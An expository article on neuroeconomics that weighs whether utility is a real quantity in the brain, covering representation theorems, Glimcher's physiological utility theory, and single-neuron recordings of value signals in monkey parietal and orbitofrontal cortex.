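# Neural value signals and whether utility is real

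## Two readings of utility and how brain activity is measured

In economics and decision theory, utility is a number that represents how much a person values an option. Someone who maximizes utility chooses the option with the highest number. Since the late 1990s, neuroscientists have found cells and regions in the frontal lobes whose activity rises and falls with the value that an animal or a human seems to place on an option. Researchers call this activity a neural value signal, and the field that studies it is neuroeconomics. Its findings have reopened an old dispute over whether utility is real. Paul Glimcher, a neuroscientist and one of the field's founders, argues that utility is physically present in the brain. Critics reply that the signals merely correlate with a number that experimenters computed from the choices.

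### How preferences become numbers

A person might always choose tea over coffee, coffee over milk, and tea over milk. A utility function assigns a number to each drink, with higher numbers for preferred drinks. Tea, coffee and milk could get 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 0 and −8, as in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Infinitely many other sets of numbers would describe this person equally well, because only their order matters. The size of the gap between tea and coffee has no meaning. Economists call this an ordinal utility function.

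Ordinal numbers don't contain enough information to rank choices that involve risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows this with two coin tosses. The first yields an option numbered 2 or one numbered 4, and the second yields an option numbered 0 or one numbered 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. But an ordinal scale allows anyone to relabel the 5 as a 10, because that option still ranks highest. The averages are then 3 and 5, and the second toss looks better.

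The philosopher Frank Ramsey found a solution in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed a simpler version in 1944. They used risky choices to measure utility. In our example, the tea drinker chooses between a guaranteed cup of coffee and a lottery that gives her tea with some probability and milk otherwise. When the chance of tea is very high she takes the lottery, and when it is very low she takes the coffee. At some chance in between, she is indifferent. If that chance is 3/4, coffee's utility is three quarters of the way from milk's to tea's. With milk set at 0 and tea at 1, coffee gets 0.75, which is also the lottery's average utility (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1).

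This procedure assumes that she ranks lotteries by their average utility, and not everybody does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which preferences allow it. Their result is a representation theorem, a proof that one can describe preferences obeying certain axioms as maximizing some utility function. Completeness requires that she can compare any two lotteries (indifference counts), and transitivity that her rankings never run in a circle. Continuity requires that, for any option ranked between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as it. Under independence, mixing the same third prize into two lotteries at the same odds never reverses her preference between them. If and only if her preferences satisfy all four, there is a function u such that she finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M exactly when

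p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ) ≥ q₁u(x₁) + … + qₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the possible prizes, the p's are their probabilities under L, and the q's are their probabilities under M. Each side is the expected utility of a lottery.

The theorem also shows that any two functions that fit the same preferences in this way differ only by a positive affine transformation, which multiplies every value by one positive number and then adds a constant. For example, multiplying the tea drinker's values by 4 and adding 1 changes milk, coffee and tea from 0, 0.75 and 1 to 1, 4 and 5. Both sets of values predict the same choice between every pair of lotteries. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Ten and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so the second temperature is "twice as hot" only in Celsius.

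The properties that stay the same after rescaling reflect her preferences. The step from milk to coffee is three times the step from coffee to tea on both scales (0.75 against 0.25, and 3 against 1). But the ratio of tea to coffee is 1.33 on the first scale and 1.25 on the second, so there is no answer to how many times better she finds tea. A utility of 4 is also neither high nor low in itself. Utilities can't be compared between people either. The same function fits two people who are both indifferent at a 3/4 chance of tea, even if one finds milk revolting and tea sublime while the other barely cares what is in the cup.

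Some people have no such function. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a famous example in the early 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy version, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The first preference requires 0.34u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller. No utility function can satisfy both requirements, so the choices of people with both preferences rule out von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to find it in the brain.

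### Cause or summary

Even if a person satisfies all four axioms, it is a further question whether the utility numbers measure anything in her. Realism about utility holds that utility is a quantity inside the agent that helps to cause and explain her choices. Constructivism holds that a utility function only summarizes her preferences or choices. Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, separates the two positions by the direction of explanation. Constructivists explain the numbers by the preferences plus some conventions, while realists take the numbers to represent something psychological that helps to produce the preferences. Elliott is writing about probabilities, which represent degrees of belief, but the same distinction can be drawn for utilities. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, calls the two readings mentalistic and behaviouristic,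 and observes that philosophers typically adopt the first and economists the second.

A realist can treat utility as a real quantity with a conventional scale, just as a pencil has the same length whether one writes 19 centimetres or 7.48 inches. A constructivist can accept that preferences are mental states which cause choices and still regard the utility function as only a summary of those preferences. *On the recent philosophy of decision theory* (Moscati, 2021) discusses the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who go further and treat "utility maximization" and "choice" as synonyms. For them, to prefer x to y just means that one would choose x over y.

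Expected utility theory has a version for each camp, and the two are easy to confuse because the formula looks the same. The version Daniel Bernoulli published in 1738 starts from the utility function. Read as psychology, it describes a chooser who multiplies the utility of each prize in a lottery by its probability, adds up the products, and picks the lottery with the largest total. Von Neumann and Morgenstern start from preferences between lotteries. The chooser takes the lottery she prefers, and the theorist derives the function u afterwards, so it plays no part in her decision. Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, adds that one function may curve upwards where the other curves downwards. A neuroscientist could therefore find something like Bernoulli's quantity in the brain without having found von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

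The best-known defence of using utility without believing in it comes from the economist Milton Friedman. In 1948 he and the statistician Leonard Savage argued that individuals "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility", whether or not they actually do. They gave the example of an expert billiards player. One can predict his shots very well by supposing that he knows the equations of motion, judges every angle exactly by eye and does the sums instantly. Nobody believes that he does, but the supposition works because he would not be an expert unless his shots ended up roughly where the equations put them. In 1953 Friedman extended the argument to economic theory in general, holding that a theory should be judged by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. He used the example of leaves on a tree, which grow as if each one were seeking as much sunlight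 as it could get.

On this view, brain recordings cannot count for or against expected utility theory as economists use it. Friedman and Savage said almost the same thing. Moscati quotes them denying that the theory's validity depends on whether psychologists can find evidence of the calculations. This protects the theory but does little to support the constructivist's position. Something in the billiards player's nervous system produces those shots, and researchers with the means to look can reasonably ask whether it resembles the equations. Friedman's argument allows economists to ignore that question, but it gives no reason to expect the answer to be no.

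The theorem cannot settle the matter either. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a certain description of the preferences exists, but their axioms don't cover what produced those preferences. Two machines could choose between lotteries over tea, coffee and milk in different ways. One stores the values 1 for tea, 0.75 for coffee and 0 for milk, and calculates each lottery's average value. The other looks up each pair of lotteries in a prewritten table. If the table agrees with the calculations, both machines satisfy the axioms and get the same u, but only the first uses u to choose. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists "this function is the agent's true utility function" as a separate premise, which must be added to the theorem to conclude anything about the agent's real utilities. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that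 such theorems cannot establish what utilities are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* accept that the derived function need not match a person's actual desires, but suggest that inference to the best explanation favours reading it as if it does. That may be right, but the preferences alone cannot show that this explanation is better than its rivals, because they fit all of them.

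Elliott describes a further complication for probabilities that also applies to utilities. The uniqueness result depends on assuming that the chooser adds up weighted values. Suppose the tea drinker's brain instead stored 1 for milk, 5.62 for coffee and 10 for tea, which are ten raised to the powers 0, 0.75 and 1, and valued a lottery by raising each prize's number to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. The lottery with a 3/4 chance of tea would then be worth 1^0.25 × 10^0.75, or 5.62, the same as coffee, and all her other choices would also stay the same. But the step from milk to coffee, which was three times as large as the step from coffee to tea, would now be about the same size. By the standard Elliott proposes, the two sets of numbers are different formats for one psychological quantity, though someone comparing a neuron's activity with the original numbers could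 easily mistake them for two quantities.

Realists can make a weaker or a stronger claim. The weaker claim is that some internal measure of the options' worth causes choices. The stronger claim is that this measure is the utility described by the representation theorems. Evidence from the brain could support the weaker claim and still leave the stronger one in doubt.

### Electrodes and scanners

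Most of that evidence comes from two neighbouring parts of the frontal lobe. The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) lies on the underside of the lobe, just above the eye sockets. It receives information about taste, smell, touch and sight, and exchanges signals with the amygdala, a deeper structure involved in emotion and in learning about rewards. Experimenters recorded value-coding neurons in the OFC of monkeys. Human brain scans most often show value signals in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobe, which overlaps with the part of the OFC nearest the midline. Laboratories draw the border between the two in different places, and a region in the monkey brain does not map neatly onto the human region of the same name, so findings in monkey OFC and human vmPFC may concern rather different tissue.

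In monkeys, researchers usually measure the firing rate of single neurons. A neuron sends signals as electrical pulses, or spikes, each about a thousandth of a second long. The experimenter lowers a thin electrode until its tip rests beside a cell, then counts the spikes in a chosen window, such as the half second after two drinks appear on a screen. Eight spikes in that half second is a firing rate of 16 spikes per second. The count varies from trial to trial even when the offer is identical, so the experimenter repeats each offer many times and takes the mean. Neuroeconomists call the mean firing rate subjective value when they take it to encode how much an option is worth to the chooser.

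Electrode recording resolves individual cells and very short times, so it can separate activity before a choice from activity after it. But even a probe that records hundreds of neurons at once misses nearly all of the millions around them, and it tends to pick up the large and active ones. Because the method requires surgery, recordings from single human neurons come mostly from patients with epilepsy whose electrodes were implanted for medical reasons.

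Most human studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) because it requires no surgery. Active brain tissue draws in more oxygen-rich blood than it needs, and oxygen-rich blood has slightly different magnetic properties from oxygen-poor blood. The scanner detects this difference in small cubes of tissue, called voxels, that are commonly two or three millimetres across. A voxel of that size in the cortex holds something like several hundred thousand neurons. The blood responds slowly, so the signal peaks around five seconds after the activity that caused it, by which time the person may well have chosen and moved on.

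fMRI can image nearly the whole brain at once, in healthy people who can choose between snacks, sums of money or anything else an experimenter can describe. But it cannot measure the activity of individual cells. If half the neurons in a voxel fire faster for better options and the other half fire more slowly, the total may hardly change, and the scan will miss two kinds of value signal that electrodes would detect. Blood flow also reflects the input a region receives as well as the spikes it sends out, so a signal in the vmPFC might come from a computation elsewhere. The air-filled sinuses near the OFC also disturb the magnetic field, which weakens the scanner's signal in parts of the region where the monkey recordings were made.

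Neither instrument measures in units of utility. A firing rate has a true zero and meaningful ratios (20 spikes per second is twice 10), but the utilities in the theorem have neither. An fMRI signal is a change from a baseline that the experimenter selects. To compare either signal with utility, researchers first estimate values from a subject's choices and then check how closely the activity follows those estimates. A close match doesn't show whether the activity drives the choice or merely accompanies it, because electrodes and scanners used in this way only record activity.

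## Glimcher's argument that utility is physically present in the brain

Friedman and Savage said only that people choose as if they calculated utilities, but Glimcher wants to drop the "as if". Wu and Glimcher (2018), in *The Emerging Standard Neurobiological Model of Decision Making*, write that people choose as they do "because, not as if", their brains contain a consistent representation of value. Glimcher had been working toward this claim for two decades. Allais's example and others like it had led economists either to narrow the reach of their theory or to settle for describing what people do. Glimcher, Dorris and Bayer (2005), in *Physiological utility theory and the neuroeconomics of choice*, looked to neurobiology for a more complete account. According to a review on the forum LessWrong, Glimcher's 2011 book *Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis* argues that a "hard theory of 'because'"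 is replacing "as if".

The argument that runs through these works has three premises:

1. A person whose choices are consistent chooses as if she gave every option a value and took the option with the highest.
2. Her brain contains neurons whose average firing rates represent how much each option is worth to her.
3. A later circuit compares these rates and picks the option with the highest, so the rates help to cause her choice.

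The conclusion is that consistent people look like utility maximizers because their brains represent the worth of options and select the maximum.

The premise about consistency is a mathematical result, which Wu and Glimcher credit to the economist Paul Samuelson's work in the 1930s. They also cite a condition that Hendrik Houthakker published in 1950. Roughly, it requires that someone who chooses A over B and B over C never chooses C over A. Choices that meet this condition can be described by a utility function, but only an ordinal one, which ranks the options. The result doesn't establish what happens in the chooser's head.

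*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (Glimcher, 2002) describes a 1977 experiment in which the biologist John Krebs and his colleagues placed hungry great tits above a conveyor belt carrying large and small mealworms. An economic model of foraging predicts that once large worms arrive often enough, a bird that is slow at handling small ones should ignore them. The birds mostly did, although they still took small worms about 10% of the time. Evolution could have produced this behaviour without giving the birds a brain that computes profitability, and Glimcher accepts that there may be little reason to expect the brain's computations to correspond to the model. His argument therefore depends on recordings from mammals, which he thought were beginning to show that they do.

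### Neurons that track reward

The early evidence came from eye movements, because monkeys can easily report a choice by looking at one of two lights. Platt and Glimcher (1999), in *Neural correlates of decision variables in parietal cortex*, recorded from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region towards the back of the brain that helps turn visual signals into eye movements. Each LIP neuron fires most when the animal is about to look at one place, called the neuron's response field. The experimenters put one light inside the recorded neuron's response field and another outside it.

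In their first experiment, a monkey stared at a yellow light in the centre while the other two lights came on. After a delay of up to 0.8 seconds, the central light turned red or green to show which light would earn the monkey juice. When the central light went out, the monkey moved its eyes. Every hundred trials or so, the experimenters changed the amount of juice that each light was worth. They kept the total constant, and each light was equally likely to be correct. They analysed only the trials on which the monkey looked into the response field. The display and the eye movement were the same on all these trials, so neither could explain a difference in firing.

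One neuron fired faster when looking at a light earned the monkey 0.26 millilitres of juice than when it earned 0.09. Of 40 neurons recorded in three monkeys, 62.5% carried significant information about the expected amount of juice at some point in the trial. For another 20 neurons, Platt and Glimcher kept the amount of juice constant and varied the probability that each light would be the correct one, for example from 20% to 80%. The firing of 75% of these neurons varied with the probability. Both effects were strongest early in the trial, before the monkey knew where it had to look. By the time the eyes moved, the firing mostly reflected the movement.

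These trials are problematic as evidence about choice. The value signal had largely faded by the time the colour of the central light showed the monkey where to look, so the signal can't have produced the decision. In a second experiment, Platt and Glimcher left out the colour cue and rewarded the monkeys for looking at either light. The monkeys looked more often at the light that offered more juice, with an average correlation of 0.89 between a light's share of the looks and its share of the juice. The experimenters estimated how the animal valued a look on each trial from the difference between the rewards it had earned from the two lights over the previous ten trials. The firing of 56% of 36 neurons tracked this estimate.

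In the neuron that Platt and Glimcher describe in most detail, the correlation between firing and estimated value never rose much above 0.2, so value accounted for at most about 4% of the variation from trial to trial. Single neurons are noisy, though, and a circuit that averages over thousands of them could recover a much clearer signal. A bigger problem for Glimcher is that the monkeys looked more often at the more valuable light, so the neurons might simply have tracked how likely the monkey was to look there. Platt and Glimcher reply that if plans for eye movements compete according to their value, the brain must still estimate that value. The brain as a whole must do so, but the estimate could be made outside LIP, with LIP receiving only the result.

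### The inspection game

To separate the value of an action from its probability, researchers need a situation in which an animal changes how often it takes the action while the action stays equally attractive. In *Activity in Posterior Parietal Cortex is Correlated with the Relative Subjective Desirability*, Dorris and Glimcher (2004) used the inspection game from game theory, in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to pay for an inspection. A monkey played the employee and a computer played the employer. The safe option, looking at a green target, always earned the monkey 0.5 units of water. The risky option, looking at a red target, earned 1 unit if the computer did not inspect and nothing if it did.

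If the computer inspects with probability p, the red target is worth 1 − p on average, which equals the safe target's 0.5 only when p is 0.5. At any other value of p, a monkey that maximizes its water should always choose the same target. If the monkey takes the risk with probability r and an inspection lowers the computer's return by I, the computer earns 2 − I − r on average when it inspects and 2 − 2r when it doesn't. The two are equal when r = I. At the Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its behaviour, the monkey should therefore take the risk on a fraction I of the trials, and its two options should be equally desirable.

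The experimenters could change how often the monkey looked at the red target by varying only the computer's cost of inspection, from 0.1 to 0.9, while keeping the monkey's own payoffs the same. Two monkeys behaved much as the theory predicts, though their rate of risky choices rose less steeply than the cost of inspection. Eight people who played the same computer for money behaved similarly.

A neuron that tracks the probability of looking at a target should have fired more as the monkey chose that target more often, whereas one that tracks how desirable the target is compared with the alternative should have kept firing at the same rate. The average firing of 52 LIP neurons did not change significantly across the five inspection costs. In separate blocks, the experimenters again used a colour cue to tell the monkey where to look, and made one target worth twice as much water as the other.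 Here LIP neurons did respond to reward size: 30 neurons fired more on average when the target in their response field carried the larger reward.

Dorris and Glimcher also estimated how the desirability of the red target might change from trial to trial as the monkey learned from its recent wins and losses. Of the 48 neurons they could analyse, 23 fired more during at least one part of the trial when the estimate was higher, and 6 fired less. They call the estimate crude, but the analysis matters because it tests the hypothesis against a predicted change in firing as well as a predicted absence of change.

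Still, Dorris and Glimcher did not measure how desirable the monkeys found the targets. They inferred that the two were equally desirable because the monkeys kept choosing both. But the average amount of water earned from the red target, relative to the green one, changed from block to block. They also suggest that the players sometimes chose the risky option to find out what the opponent was doing, since the safe option gave no information about that. A monkey that explores for this reason may choose both targets without finding them equally good. The experiment is evidence against the idea that LIP neurons only track the probability of a movement. It is weaker evidence that they track subjective desirability, and Dorris and Glimcher add that it does not test whether the same activity is related to attention.

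One more result made LIP an unlikely place to find utility. When the experimenters doubled the water for both targets, the firing of 22 neurons did not change significantly. Dorris and Glimcher concluded that the neurons encode relative desirability, which is the desirability of one option divided by the summed desirability of all the options:

relative desirability of A = D(A) / (D(A) + D(B))

Doubling both D(A) and D(B) leaves this fraction unchanged. The fraction also implies that a target's firing rate should fall when another target appears. Dorris and Glimcher predict rates of roughly half the neuron's maximum with two equal options and a third with three. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, by contrast, the utility of coffee is the same whether or not tea is also on the menu.

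### First valuation, then choice

Glimcher's later model deals with this by assigning valuation and choice to two different networks. Kable and Glimcher (2009), in *The Neurobiology of Decision*, place valuation in the vmPFC and parts of the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in learning from reward. They place choice in lateral prefrontal and parietal areas, including LIP. Wu and Glimcher add the OFC and the dopamine neurons of the midbrain to the valuation network.

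The valuation network learns and stores what things are worth. In 1997 the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues reported that dopamine neurons fire in a burst when an animal receives an unexpected reward. If a light or a sound reliably comes before the reward, the burst moves to that signal, and the neurons fire less than usual if the reward then fails to arrive. They seem to encode the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In its simplest form, the learning rule that Wu and Glimcher describe is

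new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward received − reward expected)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. A monkey that expects 0.2 millilitres of juice and gets 0.4 would raise its estimate to 0.3 if α is 0.5. After enough repetitions the estimate settles near the average reward, and the brain has a stored value to use the next time the same option comes up.

The choice network compares the values of the options. For eye movements, it consists of LIP, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that relays commands to move the eyes. The superior colliculus contains a map of possible eye movements, and the review of Glimcher's book describes the activity on it as a set of hills, one for each candidate movement. The highest hill grows and suppresses the others until its activity passes a threshold and the eyes move. Glimcher thinks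 this is how the brain performs argmax, the mathematical operation of finding the option with the highest value.

On this account, LIP neurons encode relative values because their firing rates have a narrow range, which Wu and Glimcher put at roughly 100 spikes per second. Dividing each value by the total spreads the current options over that range, whether the animal is choosing between drops of juice or whole bottles. With many options, however, the differences become small compared with the noise, and the animal may pick the wrong one. The undivided values would be in the valuation network, so researchers should look for utility there.

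Wu and Glimcher note that the two networks are heavily interconnected in both directions. There is also a rival view of where the comparison happens. The neuroscientist Camillo Padoa-Schioppa, who recorded from the OFC while monkeys chose between juices, argues that the brain compares the goods themselves there and only afterwards works out which movement will obtain the chosen one. Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions?*, writes that Glimcher has since accepted the gist of this view, though he still seems to doubt that the brain makes all its decisions between goods and none between actions. The dispute matters a great deal for anatomy, but either view would support Glimcher's argument, because in both the brain represents how much the options are worth and uses this to choose.

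### Why subjective value is not utility

Glimcher calls the quantity in the valuation network subjective value. Wu and Glimcher define it as the mean firing rate of a specific population of neurons, a real number between 0 and 1,000 spikes per second. The upper limit is about as fast as a neuron can fire. Wu and Glimcher also assume that fMRI signals are proportional to these rates, which lets them use human scans as evidence.

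Subjective value in this sense is cardinal, so the sizes of differences are meaningful, and it is unique, because a population of neurons has only one mean firing rate at a given time. It also predicts choices only with some probability. If a woman's neurons fire at 60 spikes per second on average for tea and 50 for coffee, the rates will vary around these averages, and the rate for coffee will occasionally be higher. She will usually choose tea but occasionally coffee, and she will choose coffee more often the closer the averages are. Economists' random utility models have the same structure, and Wu and Glimcher regard them as the models most closely related to their theory.

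Wu and Glimcher conclude that measurements of the nervous system "cannot be measurements of utility itself" because firing rates, unlike utilities, are unique. If the tea drinker's utilities for milk, coffee and tea are 0, 0.75 and 1, the corresponding firing rates could be 20, 50 and 60 spikes per second. These rates are a positive affine transformation of the utilities (multiply by 40 and add 20), but only the rates have meaningful ratios. Neuroeconomists therefore look for signals that correlate linearly with expected utilities or, where the utilities are only ordinal, signals that at least put the options in the same order.

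This reason is not decisive on its own. The mercury in a thermometer also has a unique height, yet it measures temperature, and a realist could likewise say that firing rates are one physical scale for utility. It is harder to answer Wu and Glimcher's claim, elsewhere in their chapter, that subjective value should be consistent with a person's choices even when those choices violate utility theory.

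Wu and Glimcher report that 82% of people took the sure $2,400 in the first of Allais's two choices, and 83% took the 33% chance of $2,500 in the second. The neurons of someone who did both could fire at, say, 52 spikes per second for the sure sum and 50 for the lottery in the first choice, and at 21 for the 33% chance of $2,500 and 20 for its alternative in the second. The rate for a lottery need not be the average of the rates for its prizes. She would then have subjective values but no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, so the two cannot be the same thing in her case.

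Wu and Glimcher's claim that subjective value should always agree with choice because it causes choice may also be circular. Experiments could refute the claim if it is meant as a prediction. But if it is part of the definition of subjective value, any neurons that failed to match the choices would not count as encoding subjective value, and the agreement would be no evidence that the theory is true.

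### The modest claim, the identity claim and five tests

The realist makes two claims. The modest realist claim is that some internal measure of the options' worth causes choices. The identity claim is stronger and says that this measure is the utility of the representation theorems.

Glimcher's texts support the modest claim. He and Wu say that people choose as they do because of the firing rates, but they call subjective value a "physical correlate of utility", which suggests that they don't equate it with utility itself. The review of *Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis* likewise reports close neural analogues of utility and maximization. Padoa-Schioppa (2015) takes a similar position in *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*. He argues that recordings in the OFC and vmPFC, together with the effects of damage to these areas, suggest that economic choices are based on the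 value signals.

The language is often bolder. "Physiological utility theory" sounds like a theory of utility, and Petracca calls Glimcher's concept "hard" utility, while the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli, who is critical of it, calls it "true" utility. Glimcher could still defend a limited version of the identity claim. If someone's choices satisfied all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and her firing rates were a positive affine transformation of her utilities, those rates would be one of her utility functions. This would have to be shown for each person, and it could never be shown for the many people whose choices violate the axioms in the way Allais described. Even where it was shown, economists such as Gul and Pesendorfer would not accept the claim, because they treat utility as only a way of describing choices.

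Five tests can establish how much of this the neural signals support.

1. Do the signals predict choices that researchers did not use to fit them? A constructivist can dismiss a match with values estimated from a subject's choices as a second record of the same choices, but a successful prediction of new ones is harder to dismiss.
2. Do they put different goods on one scale? A circuit that picks the highest firing rate can choose sensibly between food and money only if a given rate stands for the same worth in both cases. Without this common currency, the brain would need some other way to compare them.
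3. Do they have the mathematical form of a utility function? The identity claim depends on this. The signals would have to combine prizes and probabilities as expected utility does, and the signal for one option should not depend on which others are available.
4. Do they cause choices? A speedometer follows a car's speed accurately without moving the car. To justify the "because", experimenters have to change the signals and see whether the choices change too.
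5. Do they survive rival explanations? A valuable option also attracts attention and prompts the animal to prepare a movement. If activity of this kind accounts for the firing, the neurons may not represent worth at all, however closely they follow it.

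## How value-coding neurons were identified in the orbitofrontal cortex

Glimcher's first recordings came from a region that helps control eye movements, where signals for value and movement are hard to separate. In 2006 Padoa-Schioppa and the neurobiologist John Assad, both then at Harvard Medical School, reported neurons in the OFC whose firing rates varied with the value of a juice, wherever it appeared on the screen. They worked out from a monkey's choices how many drops of one juice it would accept in place of one drop of another, and used that ratio to predict firing rates.

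### From choices to a scale of value

Padoa-Schioppa (2010) describes the method in *Choices, Values and Neurons*. A monkey looks at the centre of a screen for 1.5 seconds, and then two sets of coloured squares appear. The colour shows the type of juice and the number of squares shows the amount, so the monkey might see four drops of peppermint tea on one side and one drop of grape juice on the other. After a delay of one or two seconds, it looks at the set it wants and receives that juice. The amounts and the sides change unpredictably from trial to trial. Juice A is the one the monkey prefers when the amounts are equal, and juice B is the other.

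Offered one drop of each, the monkey usually takes A. It takes B more often as the amount of B grows, and the percentage of B choices traces an S-shaped curve. Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, fit a curve of this kind to the choices of mice:

probability of choosing B = 1 / (1 + e^(−X)), where X = c + s × ln(drops of B / drops of A)

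The number s measures how steep the curve is, and so how consistently the animal chooses. The animal is indifferent when X is 0, which happens when the ratio of B to A equals e^(−c/s). Researchers call this ratio the relative value of the two juices. If s is 4 and c is −3.5, the ratio is 2.4, which they write as 1A = 2.4B. The curve then predicts that the animal will take two drops of B over one drop of A about 33% of the time, and three drops about 71%.

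The ratio depends on the monkey as well as the juices. One of Padoa-Schioppa's monkeys treated a drop of water as equal to 4.1 drops of low-sugar Kool-Aid, but another monkey, or the same one when thirstier, might have had a different ratio. The experimenters therefore estimate the ratio again in every session, using the same trials in which they record the neurons.

In a session that Padoa-Schioppa describes in *Neurobiology of economic choice* (2011), 1A was worth 2.4B to the monkey. One cell fired slowly when the monkey chose 1A or 2B and faster when it chose 2A or 4B. The table shows how such a cell would respond if it fired at 5 spikes per second plus 2 more for each unit of value. The 5 and the 2 are invented for illustration, but the 2.4 comes from the session.

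| Juice chosen | Volume (drops) | Value (in drops of B) | Firing rate (spikes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| 2B | 2 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 2A | 2 | 4.8 | 14.6 |
| 4B | 4 | 4.0 | 13.0 |
| 3A | 3 | 7.2 | 19.4 |
| 6B | 6 | 6.0 | 17.0 |

This neuron fires much faster for 2A than for 2B, which have the same volume, and twice as fast for 3A as for 1A, which are the same juice, so it isn't tracking just volume or just the type of juice. If the experimenters could serve exactly 2.4 drops of B, the cell would fire at 9.8 spikes per second, as it does for 1A. Those two rewards differ in both taste and volume, and are alike only in that this monkey, on this day, has no preference between them.

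Padoa-Schioppa also estimated the relative value of A and B from a neuron's firing, without using the fitted curve. He measured how much the cell's firing rose with each extra drop of A when the monkey chose A, and with each extra drop of B when it chose B. If the cell encodes value, the first slope divided by the second should equal the relative value. For one cell, the ratio of the slopes was 3.0 ± 1.4, and the relative value calculated from the monkey's choices was 3.2. He made the same comparison for 817 responses of this type.

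This is a better check than a simple correlation, because a neuron's firing could have risen with both juices but at the wrong relative rates. The check is not fully independent of the choices, though, because the experimenters classify a cell as encoding chosen value partly by how well its firing fits the value scale they derived from those choices. Cells whose slopes disagree badly with the choices are therefore less likely to be among the 817.

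### Three groups of neurons

The cell in the table encodes chosen value, the value of whichever juice the monkey takes. Other cells behave differently, and *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* (Onken, Xie and colleagues, 2019) describes how experimenters sort them without deciding in advance what they will find. The experimenters first discard activity that doesn't vary reliably with the offers and the choice. They then test the rest against candidate variables, such as the value of each juice on offer, the value of the rejected juice, the difference between the two values, and the number of drops chosen. Finally, they look for the smallest set of variables that explains the population well, and assign each response to the variable in that set that fits it best.

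Researchers found cells that encode three kinds of variable. Offer value cells track the value of one particular juice on offer. Chosen value cells track the value of whichever juice the monkey takes. Chosen juice cells, which the early papers call taste cells, fire at one rate when the monkey takes juice A and at another when it takes juice B, regardless of the amount. Some cells in the first two groups fire faster as value rises, and others fire more slowly.

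Across the first two experiments, Padoa-Schioppa counted 937 offer value responses and 817 chosen value responses. A response is one neuron's activity in one time window. One neuron can contribute several responses, so these counts don't show what share of the neurons belongs to each group. Many neurons in the region belong to no group. In a later experiment with 786 neurons, only 35% had activity that varied reliably with the amounts on offer and the monkey's choice.

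The groups matter to the realist because they look like parts of a mechanism for choosing. Offer values would be the input and the chosen juice the output. Chosen value depends on the monkey's choice, so it can't determine that choice, but it could be useful afterwards, for instance in learning whether the reward was as good as expected.

Chosen value cells give the clearest sign of a subjective scale, because their responses to the two juices match the rate at which the monkey trades one for the other. But only offer value cells could be driving the decision. Within a single session, an offer value cell for juice B fires in proportion to the number of drops of B, as would a cell that encoded only quantity.

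Evidence that OFC neurons encode more than the amount of a reward comes from experiments in which the reward's value changes while its amount does not. *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2021) describes an experiment in which monkeys chose between pairs of rewards. As the animals consumed more, they tired of some rewards faster than others, and the neurons' responses tracked the loss of value. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) reviews recordings in which the activity of OFC neurons reflected a monkey's trade-off between the amount of juice and the delay or physical effort needed to get it. In another experiment discussed in the review, male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and OFC neurons encoded the value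 implied by that trade.

### A third juice

Experiments with only two juices could not show whether the value signal for one juice depended on the other, so Padoa-Schioppa and Assad added a third. In 124 sessions, they offered juices A, B and C in pairs and recorded 557 neurons. An offer value cell for juice C fired according to the amount of C offered, regardless of whether the alternative was A or B. When C wasn't on offer, the cell's firing rate stayed low and did not vary with the other juices. This independence from the other juices is called menu invariance, and Dorris and Glimcher's LIP neurons seem to lack it.

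The three juices also made it possible to check whether the monkeys' values were consistent. If a monkey treats 1A as equal to 2B, and 1B as equal to 3C, it should treat 1A as equal to 6C, because 2 × 3 = 6. If it were instead indifferent between 1A and 4C, its values would be inconsistent, because one drop of A would be worth both four drops of C and six, and six are better than four. Across sessions, the product of the first two ratios closely matched the third, so the monkeys' values were transitive.

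Padoa-Schioppa thinks the two findings are connected. "These neurons could be responsible for transitivity," he said in Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007). If values are menu-invariant, meaning each option has the same value whatever it is offered against, a monkey that always picks the option with the higher value must make transitive choices. If it picks A over B and B over C, then A has a higher value than C, so it will also pick A over C.

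Transitive choices don't guarantee menu invariance. The relative desirability that LIP neurons seem to encode changes with the menu, but it is always highest for the most desirable option, so an animal that chooses the option with the highest relative desirability will still choose transitively. Evidence for menu invariance in the brain therefore had to come from the recordings, not from the monkeys' consistent choices.

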